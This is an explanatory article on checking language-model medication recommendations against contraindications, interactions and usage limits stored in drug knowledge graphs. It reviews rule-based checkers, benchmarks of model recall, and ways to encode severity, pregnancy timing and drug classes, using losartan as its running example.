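# Screening language-model medication recommendations against contraindications in a drug knowledge graph

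## Contraindications, knowledge graphs and the screening step

Contraindication screening means checking a drug against the facts about a patient before the patient takes it, to catch drugs that would do that patient more harm than good. Pharmacists do this from memory and reference works, and hospital software has done it with fixed rules for more than twenty years. Screening now has a new use because people ask large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which medicine to take, and the models can recommend a drug that is dangerous for the person asking. One safeguard stores each drug's known restrictions in a knowledge graph, a database of items linked by named relations, and removes unsafe drugs before the model reasons about which one to recommend.

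Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with a made-up consultation in *GAP*, which presents Graph-Assisted Prompts, their system for recommending medicines during a conversation. A woman with high blood pressure has mentioned that she is 30 weeks pregnant, but a language model recommends losartan, a common blood-pressure tablet, without accounting for the pregnancy. A second answer proposes labetalol, which calls for caution because she also has bronchitis. Zhong and colleagues attribute the first mistake to a detail lost in the dialogue and the second to missing knowledge about the drug.

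The first mistake could be grave because the woman, at 30 weeks, is in her third trimester. According to the Irish medicines regulator HPRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025) for Cozaar, a brand of losartan, taking drugs of this class in the second or third trimester can impair the fetus's kidneys, reduce the amniotic fluid and slow the hardening of the skull. The newborn can have kidney failure, low blood pressure and high blood potassium.

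### The kinds of restriction

A contraindication is a patient condition or circumstance in which doctors should not use a drug because the risk outweighs any likely benefit. Late pregnancy, for example, is a contraindication for losartan. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires every drug label (the official prescribing document approved by a regulator, also called the package insert) to describe the situations in which the risk of using the drug "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit". A patient's age, sex, other treatment or disease can create such a situation. Labels must list only known hazards, not theoretical ones, and must say "None" if the drug has no known contraindications. The rule remains in the eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), the continuously updated electronic edition of the code.

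A "known" hazard can include a reaction that nobody has yet seen with the drug in question. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the US regulator's advice to manufacturers, allows a contraindication for such a reaction if the drug's pharmacology makes it highly likely or animal studies raise substantial concern. The bar is still high, so a condition's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, and the label does not justify a program treating "not listed" as "safe".

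In a relative contraindication, doctors normally avoid the drug but may use it when the alternatives are worse. Zhong and colleagues give the example of labetalol in a patient with bronchitis. Sources differ on how strict to be, though. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for labetalol injection lists bronchial asthma as an outright contraindication. It also advises against using the drug at all in patients with chronic bronchitis or emphysema, because nobody has studied the injection at its usual doses in these patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to avoid the phrase "use with caution", which it considers ambiguous, and to name a concrete measure instead, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring. A program also needs a concrete instruction such as "halve the dose", because it can do very little with "caution".

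An indication is a condition that a drug is used to treat. Losartan's main indication is high blood pressure, in adults and in children from the age of six. The HPRA document also lists chronic heart failure in certain adults, which the current US label, Organon's *COZAAR (losartan potassium) tablets, for oral use* (2026), does not.

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or danger of another taken with it. Lithium, a psychiatric medicine, can build up to toxic levels in a patient who also takes a drug in losartan's class. Reports of this are very rare. The HPRA document permits the combination with caution and recommends that doctors monitor lithium in the blood if the patient needs both.

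Usage limits restrict a drug by dose, duration, age, organ function or stage of pregnancy. For high blood pressure in adults, the maximum dose of losartan is 100 mg a day. For heart failure, the Irish document allows up to 150 mg, so a dose limit can depend on the indication. Neither regulator's document recommends the drug for children under six, or for children whose kidneys filter less than 30 ml a minute (adjusted for body size).

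These categories overlap. Losartan interacts with aliskiren, another blood-pressure drug, and in patients with diabetes the combination is also contraindicated in both countries. The Irish document extends that contraindication to patients with impaired kidneys. Severe liver disease is a contraindication in Ireland, while Organon notes only that nobody has studied losartan in such patients. The category for pregnancy depends on the trimester. The Irish document does not recommend losartan in the first trimester and contraindicates it from the second. Whoever builds the database has to choose a category for each of these cases, and the choice affects which drugs the program removes.

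### A graph of five facts

Zhong and colleagues define a knowledge graph as three sets, $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{F})$: the entities, the relations and the facts. Each fact is a triple $(e_{head}, r, e_{tail})$, that is, one entity, a relation, and a second entity. Drawn on paper, the entities are the nodes of the graph and each fact is an arrow, called an edge, from one node to another. The blood-pressure case needs only a handful:

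| Node | Edge | Node |
|---|---|---|
| losartan | treats | high blood pressure |
| labetalol | treats | high blood pressure |
| losartan | contraindicated in | pregnancy, second and third trimesters |
| losartan | interacts with | lithium |
| labetalol | caution in | bronchitis |

This makes six nodes and five edges. A node can also have attributes, which are values stored with the node. For example, losartan might have the attribute "maximum daily dose for high blood pressure: 100 mg". Designers can store a drug's contraindications either as a list in one of its attributes or as a set of edges.

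To use the graph, a program starts at "high blood pressure" and follows the "treats" edges backwards to losartan and labetalol, the candidates for recommendation. It then follows each candidate's other edges forwards to collect its restrictions.

Screening is the comparison of those restrictions with the patient. In GAP's version, the attributes "contraindications", "interactions" and "usage" of a drug "exclude unsuitable medication candidates" when the matching information, for instance that the patient is pregnant, is on record in a second, smaller graph that the system builds for the patient. The bare logic fits on one line. Write $C$ for the candidate drugs, $P$ for the patient facts and $R(d)$ for the restrictions on drug $d$. The drugs that survive are

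$$C_{safe} = \{\, d \in C : \text{no restriction in } R(d) \text{ matches } P \,\}.$$

The rule correctly removes losartan for the pregnant woman. But if the program treats "caution in bronchitis" as a restriction like any other, the rule also removes labetalol. $C_{safe}$ is then empty, and the program has no drug to recommend for her high blood pressure. If the program had stored the bronchitis fact as a reason to mark the drug, labetalol would have stayed on the list with a warning.

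Another weakness of the formula is that a restriction matches only if the relevant fact is in $P$. If nobody has recorded whether the patient is pregnant, the rule gives the same result as if she were not.

### Checks by rule before language models

Hospitals and pharmacies have long used software that compares each new prescription with hand-written rules such as "if the patient is pregnant and the order contains losartan, show an alert". Magid and Raebel (2024), in *Improving Drug Safety*, describe a project at the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente Colorado that developed a pharmacy alert system using linked patient data between 2003 and 2007. Pregnancy was among the dangers that such software addressed early. Raebel, Carroll and Kelleher (2007), in *Randomized trial to improve prescribing safety during pregnancy*, tested computerized decision support intended to keep pregnant patients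 from being prescribed contraindicated medicines, and found that it made prescribing safer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, describe one hospital's rule checker, which doctors and pharmacists coded by hand and have maintained for over two decades. Language models mainly change when the check happens. The older software reviews an order that a doctor has already written, whereas the safeguard in GAP acts while a program is still choosing the drug.

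### The four parts of the safeguard

The safeguard consists of stored restrictions, patient facts, matching and blocking, in that order. A fault in any one is enough to let losartan through.

Most of the restrictions stored in the graph ultimately come from drug labels, but a label's "Contraindications" section can omit a serious risk. In the US losartan label, that section has two entries: allergy to an ingredient, and use with aliskiren in patients with diabetes. Organon puts pregnancy in a boxed warning at the top of the label, headed "fetal toxicity", and again under "Warnings and Precautions". This is broadly consistent with FDA guidance, which gives serious danger to the fetus from a whole class of drugs as a typical subject for a boxed warning. A human reader could hardly miss the box, but a program that takes contraindications only from the "Contraindications" section would produce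 a graph with no connection between losartan and pregnancy.

The patient facts are one patient's conditions, measurements, current drugs and circumstances, in a form that a program can compare with the graph. In a conversation, the patient gives them piecemeal and in their own words. Hospital records are not much tidier. Zhu and colleagues point out that details such as poor kidney function or frailty in old age rarely have their own database field and are found in clinical notes and laboratory reports. When they compared the old rule checker with a pharmacist's review of real prescriptions, the checker found none of the true problems in the category of special patient groups.

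Matching determines whether a fact and a restriction are about the same thing. "30 weeks pregnant" and "third trimester" have no word in common, so the program has to convert weeks into trimesters. Bronchitis is harder to match because the woman in the example has bronchitis, while the Pfizer document refers to chronic bronchitis. A program that compares only the words could connect the two wrongly or fail to connect them when it should.

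After a match, the program blocks the drug by either deleting it from the list or marking it. A pre-screen removes or marks candidate drugs before the language model reasons about them, while a post-check examines the drugs the model has already proposed. GAP uses a pre-screen and passes its findings to the model as sentences in the prompt.

### Missed risks and false blocks

The safeguard can make two kinds of error. A missed risk is an unsafe drug that the check lets through, such as losartan when the patient facts omit the pregnancy. A false block is the removal of an appropriate drug, such as labetalol if its benefit to the pregnant woman outweighs the risk from her bronchitis. It would be easy to eliminate either error alone, by removing every drug to avoid missed risks or removing none to avoid false blocks.

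Results from the old rule checker give an idea of how often both errors occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 real inpatient records and their prescriptions for five types of problem, making 500 checks. A senior pharmacist using the team's own drug database found a genuine problem in 37 of them. The rule checker found 25 of the 37 and missed 12, so its recall, the share of genuine problems found, was 67.6%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 52.1%, which implies about 48 alerts, 23 of them false. The same pharmacist had raised no false alarms when reviewing the prescriptions from memory alone, but had found only 17 of the 37 problems.

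The counts are small and come from a single hospital. One pharmacist judged which problems were genuine, so the figures would leave out any risk that both the database and the pharmacist missed. The true number of missed risks may therefore be higher.

The rule checker's precision was only 52%, mostly because real problems were rare. Of the 500 points, 463 were in order, and the checker raised a false alert at about 23 of those, or 5%. Because sound prescriptions outnumbered faulty ones by more than twelve to one, these false alerts made up almost half of all alerts. A screen that checks a language model's long lists of mostly harmless drugs is likely to have low precision for the same reason.

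The harm from a false positive differs between the two settings, however. In the hospital, the pharmacist can dismiss the warning, and the harm comes slowly through alert fatigue, in which people who see too many pointless warnings begin to ignore the valid ones. A pre-screen that deletes candidates removes the drug before the model has considered it, and unless the program also reports its deletions, nobody downstream sees a warning they could overrule.

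## How well language models recall contraindications on their own

On simple cases, the best models in 2026 tests come fairly close to reliably remembering which patients should avoid which drugs. A model that could do this reliably could screen its own recommendations without a database. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, asked 28 models medication-safety questions about patients described to them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87.7% correctly, but its score fell to 69.9% on sets of nearly identical patients for whom the right answer differed. Every other model did worse on both kinds of question.

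Small models do much worse than this. They recall what a drug treats fairly well but barely beat guessing on who should avoid it, probably in part because of their training text.

### Contraindications in ordinary text

Language models tend to recall a fact better when it appears often in their training text, and a drug's indications appear more often than its contraindications. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured the difference for 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph that records both. For each drug, they picked three indications and three contraindications at random, then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 PubMed abstracts for each condition's exact name or a common alternative. The two sources together mention 29.0% of the indications and 15.9% of the contraindications.

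The comparison would be unfair if it set the indications of famous drugs, which have long articles and thousands of papers, against the contraindications of obscure ones. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compare each drug only with itself, using a within-drug odds ratio. Write $I_d^+$ and $I_d^-$ for the numbers of drug $d$'s sampled indications that the text mentions and omits, and $C_d^+$ and $C_d^-$ for the same counts of contraindications. Because every drug has six sampled facts, the formula (a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio) simplifies to

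$$OR = \frac{\sum_d I_d^+ \, C_d^-}{\sum_d I_d^- \, C_d^+}.$$

One way to read this is to pair each of a drug's three indications with each of its three contraindications, which makes nine pairs. The top of the fraction counts the pairs in which the text mentions only the indication, and the bottom counts those in which it mentions only the contraindication. If the text mentions two of a drug's indications and one of its contraindications, the drug adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the top and 1 × 1 = 1 to the bottom. A drug adds nothing to either sum if the text mentions all six facts, or none. Over all 574 drugs the ratio is 2.19, so pairs with only the indication are a little over twice as common as pairs with only the contraindication. (The ratio of the plain percentages is smaller, about 1.8.)

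Rayeed and colleagues found official US labels for 472 of the drugs. These labels mention the two kinds of fact almost equally often (odds ratio 1.05), although most of the contraindications appear outside the section with that name. This suggests that the contraindications are not too obscure for anyone to write down. Devoting half of each drug's PubMed search to adverse effects and contraindications raised coverage of contraindications by only 1.2 points, which did not close the gap.

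The gap between the percentages is more informative than their absolute values. PrimeKG often records a narrow condition, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, and the search counts the fact as missing if a text mentions only "myasthenia gravis". Even the full drug labels mention fewer than a quarter of the sampled facts by this count.

Ordinary text seldom states a contraindication as a formal prohibition. Four annotators read a sample of the matching sentences and classed more than 80% of those about contraindications as warnings or precautions, and only 10% to 11% as formal prohibitions. A model that learns from such sentences has little evidence for deciding whether a drug should be used with care or should not be used at all.

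### Small models and the same gap

Rayeed and colleagues then turned 600 indications and 600 contraindications into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the true condition and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. They tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The versions had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy on indications rose 18.3 points, from 31.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy on contraindications rose 5.0 points, and no version scored above 27.2%.

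Missing text can't be the whole explanation, because even where Wikipedia mentions the fact, the largest version answered 84.2% of indication questions correctly and only 40.0% of contraindication questions. The contraindication figure comes from just 40 questions, but the difference is large. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles put a drug's uses at the start and its warnings in long lists. They also note that developers do not publish their exact training text, so the link between coverage and accuracy is a correlation.

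In a harder test, the wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and the models could also answer that they had too little information. Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3.1-8B declined to answer more than half of the contraindication questions. OLMo-2-7B rarely declined and got 64% of the contraindication questions wrong. An accuracy score counts both as failures, although declining to answer is much safer for a patient than giving a wrong answer.

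Rayeed and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the harder questions again, this time with a passage about the drug in the prompt. When the passage mentioned the condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. The models therefore used a written contraindication at least as well as a written indication, which is a good reason to look contraindications up rather than rely on the models' recall. When the passage mentioned neither the condition nor anything related to it, accuracy fell, mainly because the models declined to answer more often, as they should.

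These results all come from small open models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. Much larger commercial models may not be as close to guessing.

### Older models in simulated consultations

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RxSafeBench*, tested larger but now dated models on a task closer to a real request for advice. They generated 2,443 doctor-patient consultations, 1,063 involving a contraindication and 1,380 involving a drug interaction. After each consultation, the model had to choose among three drugs. One was unrelated to the symptoms, one treated them but was unsafe for this patient, and one treated them safely.

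DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. On interactions, seven of the eight models scored below the one in three expected from random guessing.

Some medical knowledge can lead a model to score below chance here. Suppose a model always rules out the unrelated drug. Choosing at random between the other two would give a score of 50%, so to score 30% it has to choose the unsafe drug 70% of the time. The test's design may well encourage this choice, since Zhao and colleagues generated each dialogue from the unsafe drug's list of indications. The symptoms therefore fit that drug well, and a model that matches drugs to symptoms without checking for interactions will tend to pick it.

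The scores also depend on the team's own database, compiled from medical websites. A drug counts as safe if its entry does not list the contraindication or interaction in the dialogue. If the entry is incomplete, the "safe" option may be dangerous, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. GPT-4 did the final vetting of the cases, so the benchmark may still contain errors that a clinician would have caught. These models could perform somewhat better than the scores indicate.

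Another 2025 test, described in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues), had much more input from doctors. Thirty-two specialists developed and reviewed its 2,069 open-ended questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for avoiding absolutely contraindicated drugs, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.62, DeepSeek-R1 0.67 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.48. MedGPT, a medical model from Medlinker, scored 0.92, but Medlinker employees led the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.09. It also scored 0.10 on diagnosing common conditions, so the cause was probably something in the test set-up rather than its knowledge of drugs.

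### Frontier models in 2026

The 2026 tests give a better idea of how much the strongest models still miss. They test whether the models remember what drug labels contain and whether they apply it to the right patients. None repeats Rayeed and colleagues' comparison of a drug's indications with its own contraindications, so it is unclear whether that gap persists in large models.

Language models still recall the exact content of drug labels poorly. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to build about 17,000 questions from 700 drug labels. Without any text to consult, Claude Opus answered 36.9% of factual questions correctly, GPT-5.1 34.3% and GPT-5.2 29.2%. With the relevant passage in the prompt, all three scored about 80%. With the whole label they scored only about 55%, and scores were lower for longer labels, which suggests that giving a model the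 few relevant lines helps more than giving it the complete document. A graph that returns one drug's restrictions supplies roughly those lines. The questions cover everything in a label, including details such as how food affects absorption, and models may well remember major contraindications better. The automatic grading could also penalise an answer that was fuller than the reference answer.

Hou and colleagues wrote questions that more closely resemble a screening decision. They took rules from official sources on medicines in old age, pregnancy and childhood, and wrote 284 questions about fixed cases. Another 183 questions, nearly all in pairs, change one fact about the patient. For instance, a pair about losartan could describe the same woman first as 30 weeks pregnant and then as not pregnant, with the same drugs to choose from. In most pairs, the safety rule applies to only one of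 the two cases. A model gets credit only if it selects all the correct options and no others.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases, rule applies | Changed cases, rule does not apply | Both halves of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |

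Three of these four models did worst on single questions when the danger was absent. Hou and colleagues report that the models' reasoning often mentioned the changed fact, but their answers kept the old warning. The models seem to have learned to associate a drug with a danger, but less reliably with the condition that makes it dangerous. A pre-screen that only removes drugs would not prevent the resulting false blocks, because the model could still reject a suitable drug that the screen left on the list.

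Newer versions are not always safer, either. GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5 in every column, so anyone who relies on a model's recall of contraindications would have to retest it after each update.

Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier than it is in a chat, where nobody lists the options. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on free-text answers to 47 questions about women's health, without reference material. The share of answers that dealt adequately with contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3% across models. An unsafe statement or omission appeared in 12.8% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.5% of those from GPT-5.4. The judge was another Claude model. GPT-5.4, as second judge, gave the same overall grade to only about half of the answers, though it ranked the models in much the same order. This disagreement and the small number of questions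 make the exact harm rates uncertain.

Language models still have trouble accounting for pregnancy in free-text answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the advice that six models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, gave to different kinds of people who wanted to stop smoking. With no special instructions, all six named nicotine replacement and prescription drugs about as often to pregnant users as to others, in 62% to 90% of answers to the pregnancy question. Counting names is a crude measure of what the models recommended, because an answer can name a drug in order to warn against it. After the researchers added a prompt with an exception for medical differences, five of the models named the drugs to warn against them, while Grok 4.3 mostly stopped naming them and referred the user to a prenatal provider. The prompt contained no drug database, so the models could evidently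 produce the warning from memory but did not do so dependably without that prompt.

Errors about usage limits can also skew in one direction. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with 2025 guidelines on how long patients must stop blood thinners before regional anaesthesia, such as a spinal block. ChatGPT agreed with the guidelines in 64% of its answers and Gemini in 62%. But ChatGPT gave too short a time in 20% and never too long, and gave no specific time in the remaining 16%. Gemini was too short in 12% and too cautious in 22%. Too short a pause is the dangerous mistake because the drug may still be active when the needle goes in, so two models with nearly equal accuracy can carry quite different risks.

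In some cases, the model probably knows the contraindication but overlooks the relevant detail in the patient's record. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions built from real hospital records, with long histories and wrong options that only details in the record can rule out. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. To test whether such errors come from missing knowledge, Chen and colleagues took 137 cases in which two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list. When asked the same questions with the list repeated at the end, the models avoided every drug on it in 117 cases (85.4%).

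Repeating a fact helps only if the record already states it in usable form. GPT-5.4 also chose intravenous magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient whose creatinine was 2.3 mg/dL, a sign of impaired kidney function. The model failed to infer this from the number. A person or program needed to translate the laboratory value into "impaired kidneys" and connect that with the drug.

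## How a graph stores contraindications, interactions and usage limits

A graph stores the link between magnesium sulfate and impaired kidneys, which GPT-5.4 missed, as two nodes and an edge. Public graphs store tens of thousands of contraindications in this form. An edge is enough to raise a warning, but it often lacks the details a program needs to decide whether the warning applies to a particular patient.

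### Plain edges in PrimeKG

PrimeKG, the graph behind Rayeed and colleagues' test questions, is a large example. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes merging 20 data sources into a graph of 129,375 nodes, including 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases. Each edge stores the name of the relation and the index numbers of the two nodes. Rayeed and colleagues give the example of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which is contraindicated in people with myasthenia gravis because it can worsen their muscle weakness. In PrimeKG's format, this becomes the word "contraindication" and the index numbers of the ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis nodes.

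PrimeKG takes its edges between drugs and diseases from DrugCentral, an open drug database that Halip, Avram and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploring DrugCentral*. PrimeKG's counts differ somewhat from DrugCentral's because PrimeKG uses an earlier copy of the database and translates the conditions into another vocabulary.

| Relation | PrimeKG edges | DrugCentral pairs, 2022 release |
|---|---|---|
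| contraindication | 30,675 | 27,671 |
| indication | 9,388 | 11,775 |
| off-label use | 2,568 | 2,542 |

An off-label use is one that doctors practise without a regulator's approval. PrimeKG stores every edge in both directions, so its file has 61,350 contraindication rows, twice the number of distinct facts. The text by Chandak and colleagues reports 26,698 indication edges and 8,642 contraindication edges for the data from DrugCentral, but the two labels seem to be swapped, since every other count has many more contraindications than indications.

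DrugCentral's team took its contraindications up to 2012 from OMOP, a research data model. OMOP's successor project then restricted access, and the team has since collected contraindications by hand from drug labels. The database uses 1,467 terms for the conditions that rule a drug out. According to Halip and colleagues, 1,206 of these have a code in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for medical records. A program that compares codes cannot match the other 261 with a patient's record. *InContext*, a project that collected the medical context of indications, found a similar problem there: roughly 22% of the DrugCentral indications in its sample came from OMOP without a usable code.

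Plain edges are still good enough for some purposes. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* compares DrugCentral's pairs with the conditions of 46,770 people in a US survey to estimate how often people take drugs that are contraindicated for them. Some wrong matches are tolerable in a population estimate, but a safeguard makes decisions about individual patients, and a wrong match denies a patient a suitable drug.

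### What a plain edge leaves out

The restrictions on losartan and labetalol show how much information disappears when a fact has only three fields.

| Missing detail | Example | Effect on an automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Asthma rules out labetalol, while bronchitis calls for caution | The program treats both conditions alike |
| Dose | Losartan has a limit of 100 mg a day for high blood pressure | An excessive dose passes |
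| Stage of pregnancy | Ireland contraindicates losartan from the second trimester | The program cannot distinguish week 8 from week 30 |
| Route | Pfizer's advice on bronchitis concerns labetalol injection | The tablet receives the same restriction |
| Evidence | Severe liver disease is a contraindication for losartan in Ireland but not in the US | Nobody can see which regulator's rule the edge represents |
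| Date | PrimeKG's copy of DrugCentral dates from June 2021 | Later changes to labels are missing, with no sign that they are |

A restriction can also involve more than two things, as in the ban on combining losartan with aliskiren in patients with diabetes. An edge between the two drugs would forbid the combination for everyone. An edge between losartan and diabetes would be worse, because it would forbid a drug that doctors prescribe to many people with diabetes to protect their kidneys.

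Such details are common in labels, at least for indications. In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Constructing Knowledge Graphs*, Alharbi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for medical context, such as an age group or a second drug the patient must also take, in sentences about indications. It found such context in 71% of the sentences. In an older, hand-made graph of neurological drugs, the share was 64%. Alharbi and colleagues point out that DrugCentral stores none of this context. They did not count contraindications, but the losartan label suggests that these also depend heavily on context.

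### Qualifiers and restriction nodes

One remedy is to attach the missing details to the edge as qualifiers. *AskGLP1* (2026), which describes a graph of online posts by people taking a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, gives a compact notation for this. Each edge is

$$e = (d, r, c, a),$$

where $d$ is the drug, $r$ the relation, $c$ the medical concept at the other end and $a$ a set of attributes. In that graph, the attributes include the date of the post and the passage that supports the edge. A losartan entry in the same notation could be

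$$(\text{losartan},\ \text{contraindicated in},\ \text{pregnancy},\ \{\text{trimester: 2 to 3; source: HPRA 2025}\}).$$

*A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification* (Ryzhenko, Burlaka and colleagues, 2026) adds attributes for intensity and frequency, so that a rare but lethal effect can outweigh a common mild one. It also describes a contraindication that applies only if the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. The program has to read these attributes. If it reads only the drug, the relation and the condition, it will treat a conditional restriction as absolute and block the drug for patients with healthy kidneys.

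Qualifiers do not solve the problem of losartan, aliskiren and diabetes, because an edge still joins only two nodes. Writing "diabetes" into an attribute of the losartan–aliskiren edge would record the rule, but as a piece of text with no connection to the diabetes node and its subtypes. A cleaner solution is to make the restriction a node of its own:

| Node | Edge | Node or value |
|---|---|---|
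| restriction 1 | applies to | losartan |
| restriction 1 | together with | aliskiren |
| restriction 1 | in patients with | diabetes |
| restriction 1 | severity | contraindicated |
| restriction 1 | source | US losartan label, 2026 |

The program blocks losartan only if the patient takes aliskiren and has diabetes. To check this, it must go from the drug to the restriction and then to the restriction's conditions, which is one more step than before.

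SIDEKICK, a graph built from US drug labels with the help of a language model, stores each contraindication as a separate node. In *SIDEKICK*, Ashhad, Mashkova and colleagues (2026) report 5,891 such nodes for diseases, 4,047 for phenotypes (observable signs and symptoms) and 2,936 for other drugs. Each node links to its source label, so a pharmacist who doubts a restriction can check the original document, which is impossible with a PrimeKG edge.

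In SIDEKICK, Ashhad and colleagues attach each contraindication to a set of active ingredients rather than to a branded product, which avoids repeating the same fact for every manufacturer's tablet. But an injection and a tablet with the same ingredients then share a restriction, and the route is recorded only in the source label. A restriction node can hold route, dose and severity, but they use it mainly to record the source.

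### Four ways to store a pregnancy restriction

A graph can store a pregnancy restriction only if it can represent pregnancy, which doesn't fit well into a graph of diseases. PrimeKG has ten types of node, including proteins, body parts and environmental exposures, but none for a patient's circumstances. SIDEKICK's contraindication nodes link only to diseases, phenotypes and drugs, and its builders had trouble matching terms for patient groups to standard vocabularies. A screening program that relies on either graph may need a separate source for pregnancy restrictions.

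The simplest way to store a contraindication is as a yes/no attribute, such as "contraindicated in pregnancy: yes". The check requires only the fact that the patient is pregnant, so it works even when the patient's record has little detail. This suits losartan, which is unsuitable at every stage of pregnancy. The NHS page *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking losartan* tells pregnant patients to stop the drug and talk to a doctor straight away, and in any case to be off it by week 12. For a drug that is dangerous only in the third trimester, the same attribute would wrongly block recommendations during the first six months. It also misses patients who are planning a pregnancy, because they do not match "pregnant", even though the NHS advises women on losartan to use contraception and plan any pregnancy with a doctor.

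A contraindication can also carry a grade, which records its severity but not its timing. South Korea's drug utilisation review, a public set of safety rules for prescribing and dispensing, gives drugs that are contraindicated in pregnancy grade 1 or grade 2. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, quote the entry for a tablet called Adone. It is grade 2 because animal studies showed more stillbirths and lower survival of the offspring, and the entry describes the drug as contraindicated "in principle". A pre-screen could use the two grades to delete one group of drugs and mark the other, but Bang and colleagues' question-answering system treats both as plain contraindications. Its answers are worded more carefully for drugs with no grade, stating that the rules do not list the drug as contraindicated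 and leaving its use to the doctor's judgement.

The United States used to label drugs for risk in pregnancy with the letters A, B, C, D and X, which did not form a simple scale of rising danger. D meant there was evidence of risk to the human fetus but the benefit might still justify the drug, while X meant the risk clearly outweighed any benefit. A program that blocked every D drug would therefore have been stricter than the category. Under a rule that took effect in 2015, the FDA began replacing the letters with narrative text that summarises the risk, the clinical considerations and the data.

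Narrative text can keep the nuance that a letter code loses. A language model can read it, but a program that compares fields cannot use it directly. For instance, the American *Losartan (Monograph)* contains the instruction "If pregnancy is detected, discontinue as soon as possible." This is for doctors whose patients already take losartan. To screen losartan as a candidate drug, a person or a model first has to turn the instruction into "do not start in pregnancy". The text is most useful next to a coded entry, where a reader can check the code against it.

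A range records the timing. The Irish rule for losartan becomes two entries, "not recommended" for the first trimester and "contraindicated" from the start of the second until birth. If $g$ is the week of pregnancy and a restriction covers weeks $a$ to $b$, it matches when

$$a \le g \le b.$$

The range allows a precise check, but conventions differ on whether week 13 belongs to the first or the second trimester, so the database should store the weeks it assumes along with the trimester. A patient may also say that she is pregnant without saying how far along she is. The comparison then has no value for $g$, and a program that treats this as "no match" would fail to flag losartan. It is safer to apply the strictest entry or ask her for the week.

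None of these forms is enough alone. Storing a range with a severity for each period, together with the source text and a yes/no fallback, would cover most cases, but it would mean more work for whoever fills in the database.

### Interactions and drug classes

A graph naturally stores an interaction as an edge between two drugs. PrimeKG has 2,672,628 of these edges from DrugBank, another drug database, but it lists each pair twice, so there are 1,336,314 distinct pairs. The average drug in the graph interacts with about 336 others. The number is probably higher for common medicines, because the average includes experimental drugs with little on record. A pre-screen that removed every candidate with an edge to one of the patient's current drugs would discard many usable medicines.

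Severity is also missing from plain interaction edges. Losartan with lithium, which calls for monitoring, would look the same as losartan with aliskiren, which is contraindicated in diabetes. A useful edge therefore needs a severity and preferably an action, such as "monitor lithium". It should also have a direction. Losartan can raise the level of lithium, so lithium is the drug to monitor, but PrimeKG loses this direction by adding a reverse edge to every pair.

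The Korean rules have no severity field for interactions because they list only combinations that patients should not take at all. For example, one entry forbids taking a tablet called Clocin with Simvatin because of the risk of muscle damage. A program can simply block every listed combination, but if it used only this list, it would not warn about milder interactions that call for monitoring.

A graph can also reveal an interaction that nobody has entered as an edge. Many drugs depend on a liver enzyme called CYP3A4 to break them down. If drug A inhibits the enzyme and drug B needs it, B can build up in the body. Ryzhenko and colleagues store the two halves as separate edges:

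$$\text{drug A} \xrightarrow{\ \text{inhibits}\ } \text{CYP3A4} \xleftarrow{\ \text{metabolised by}\ } \text{drug B}.$$

A program that follows this path can connect A with B even if neither label mentions the other drug. However, the path doesn't show how much B's level rises. Weak and strong inhibitors produce the same path unless the edges record the strength of inhibition, so a match is better grounds for a warning than for removing the drug from the recommendations.

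Drug classes save work in a similar way. Losartan belongs to the angiotensin receptor blockers, and the danger to the fetus is common to the class. Designers can store the restriction once, on a node for the class, and let each member inherit it. If $R_0(x)$ stands for the restrictions stored directly on a drug or class $x$, and $K(d)$ for all the classes above drug $d$, the full set for the drug is

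$$R(d) = R_0(d) \cup \bigcup_{k \in K(d)} R_0(k).$$

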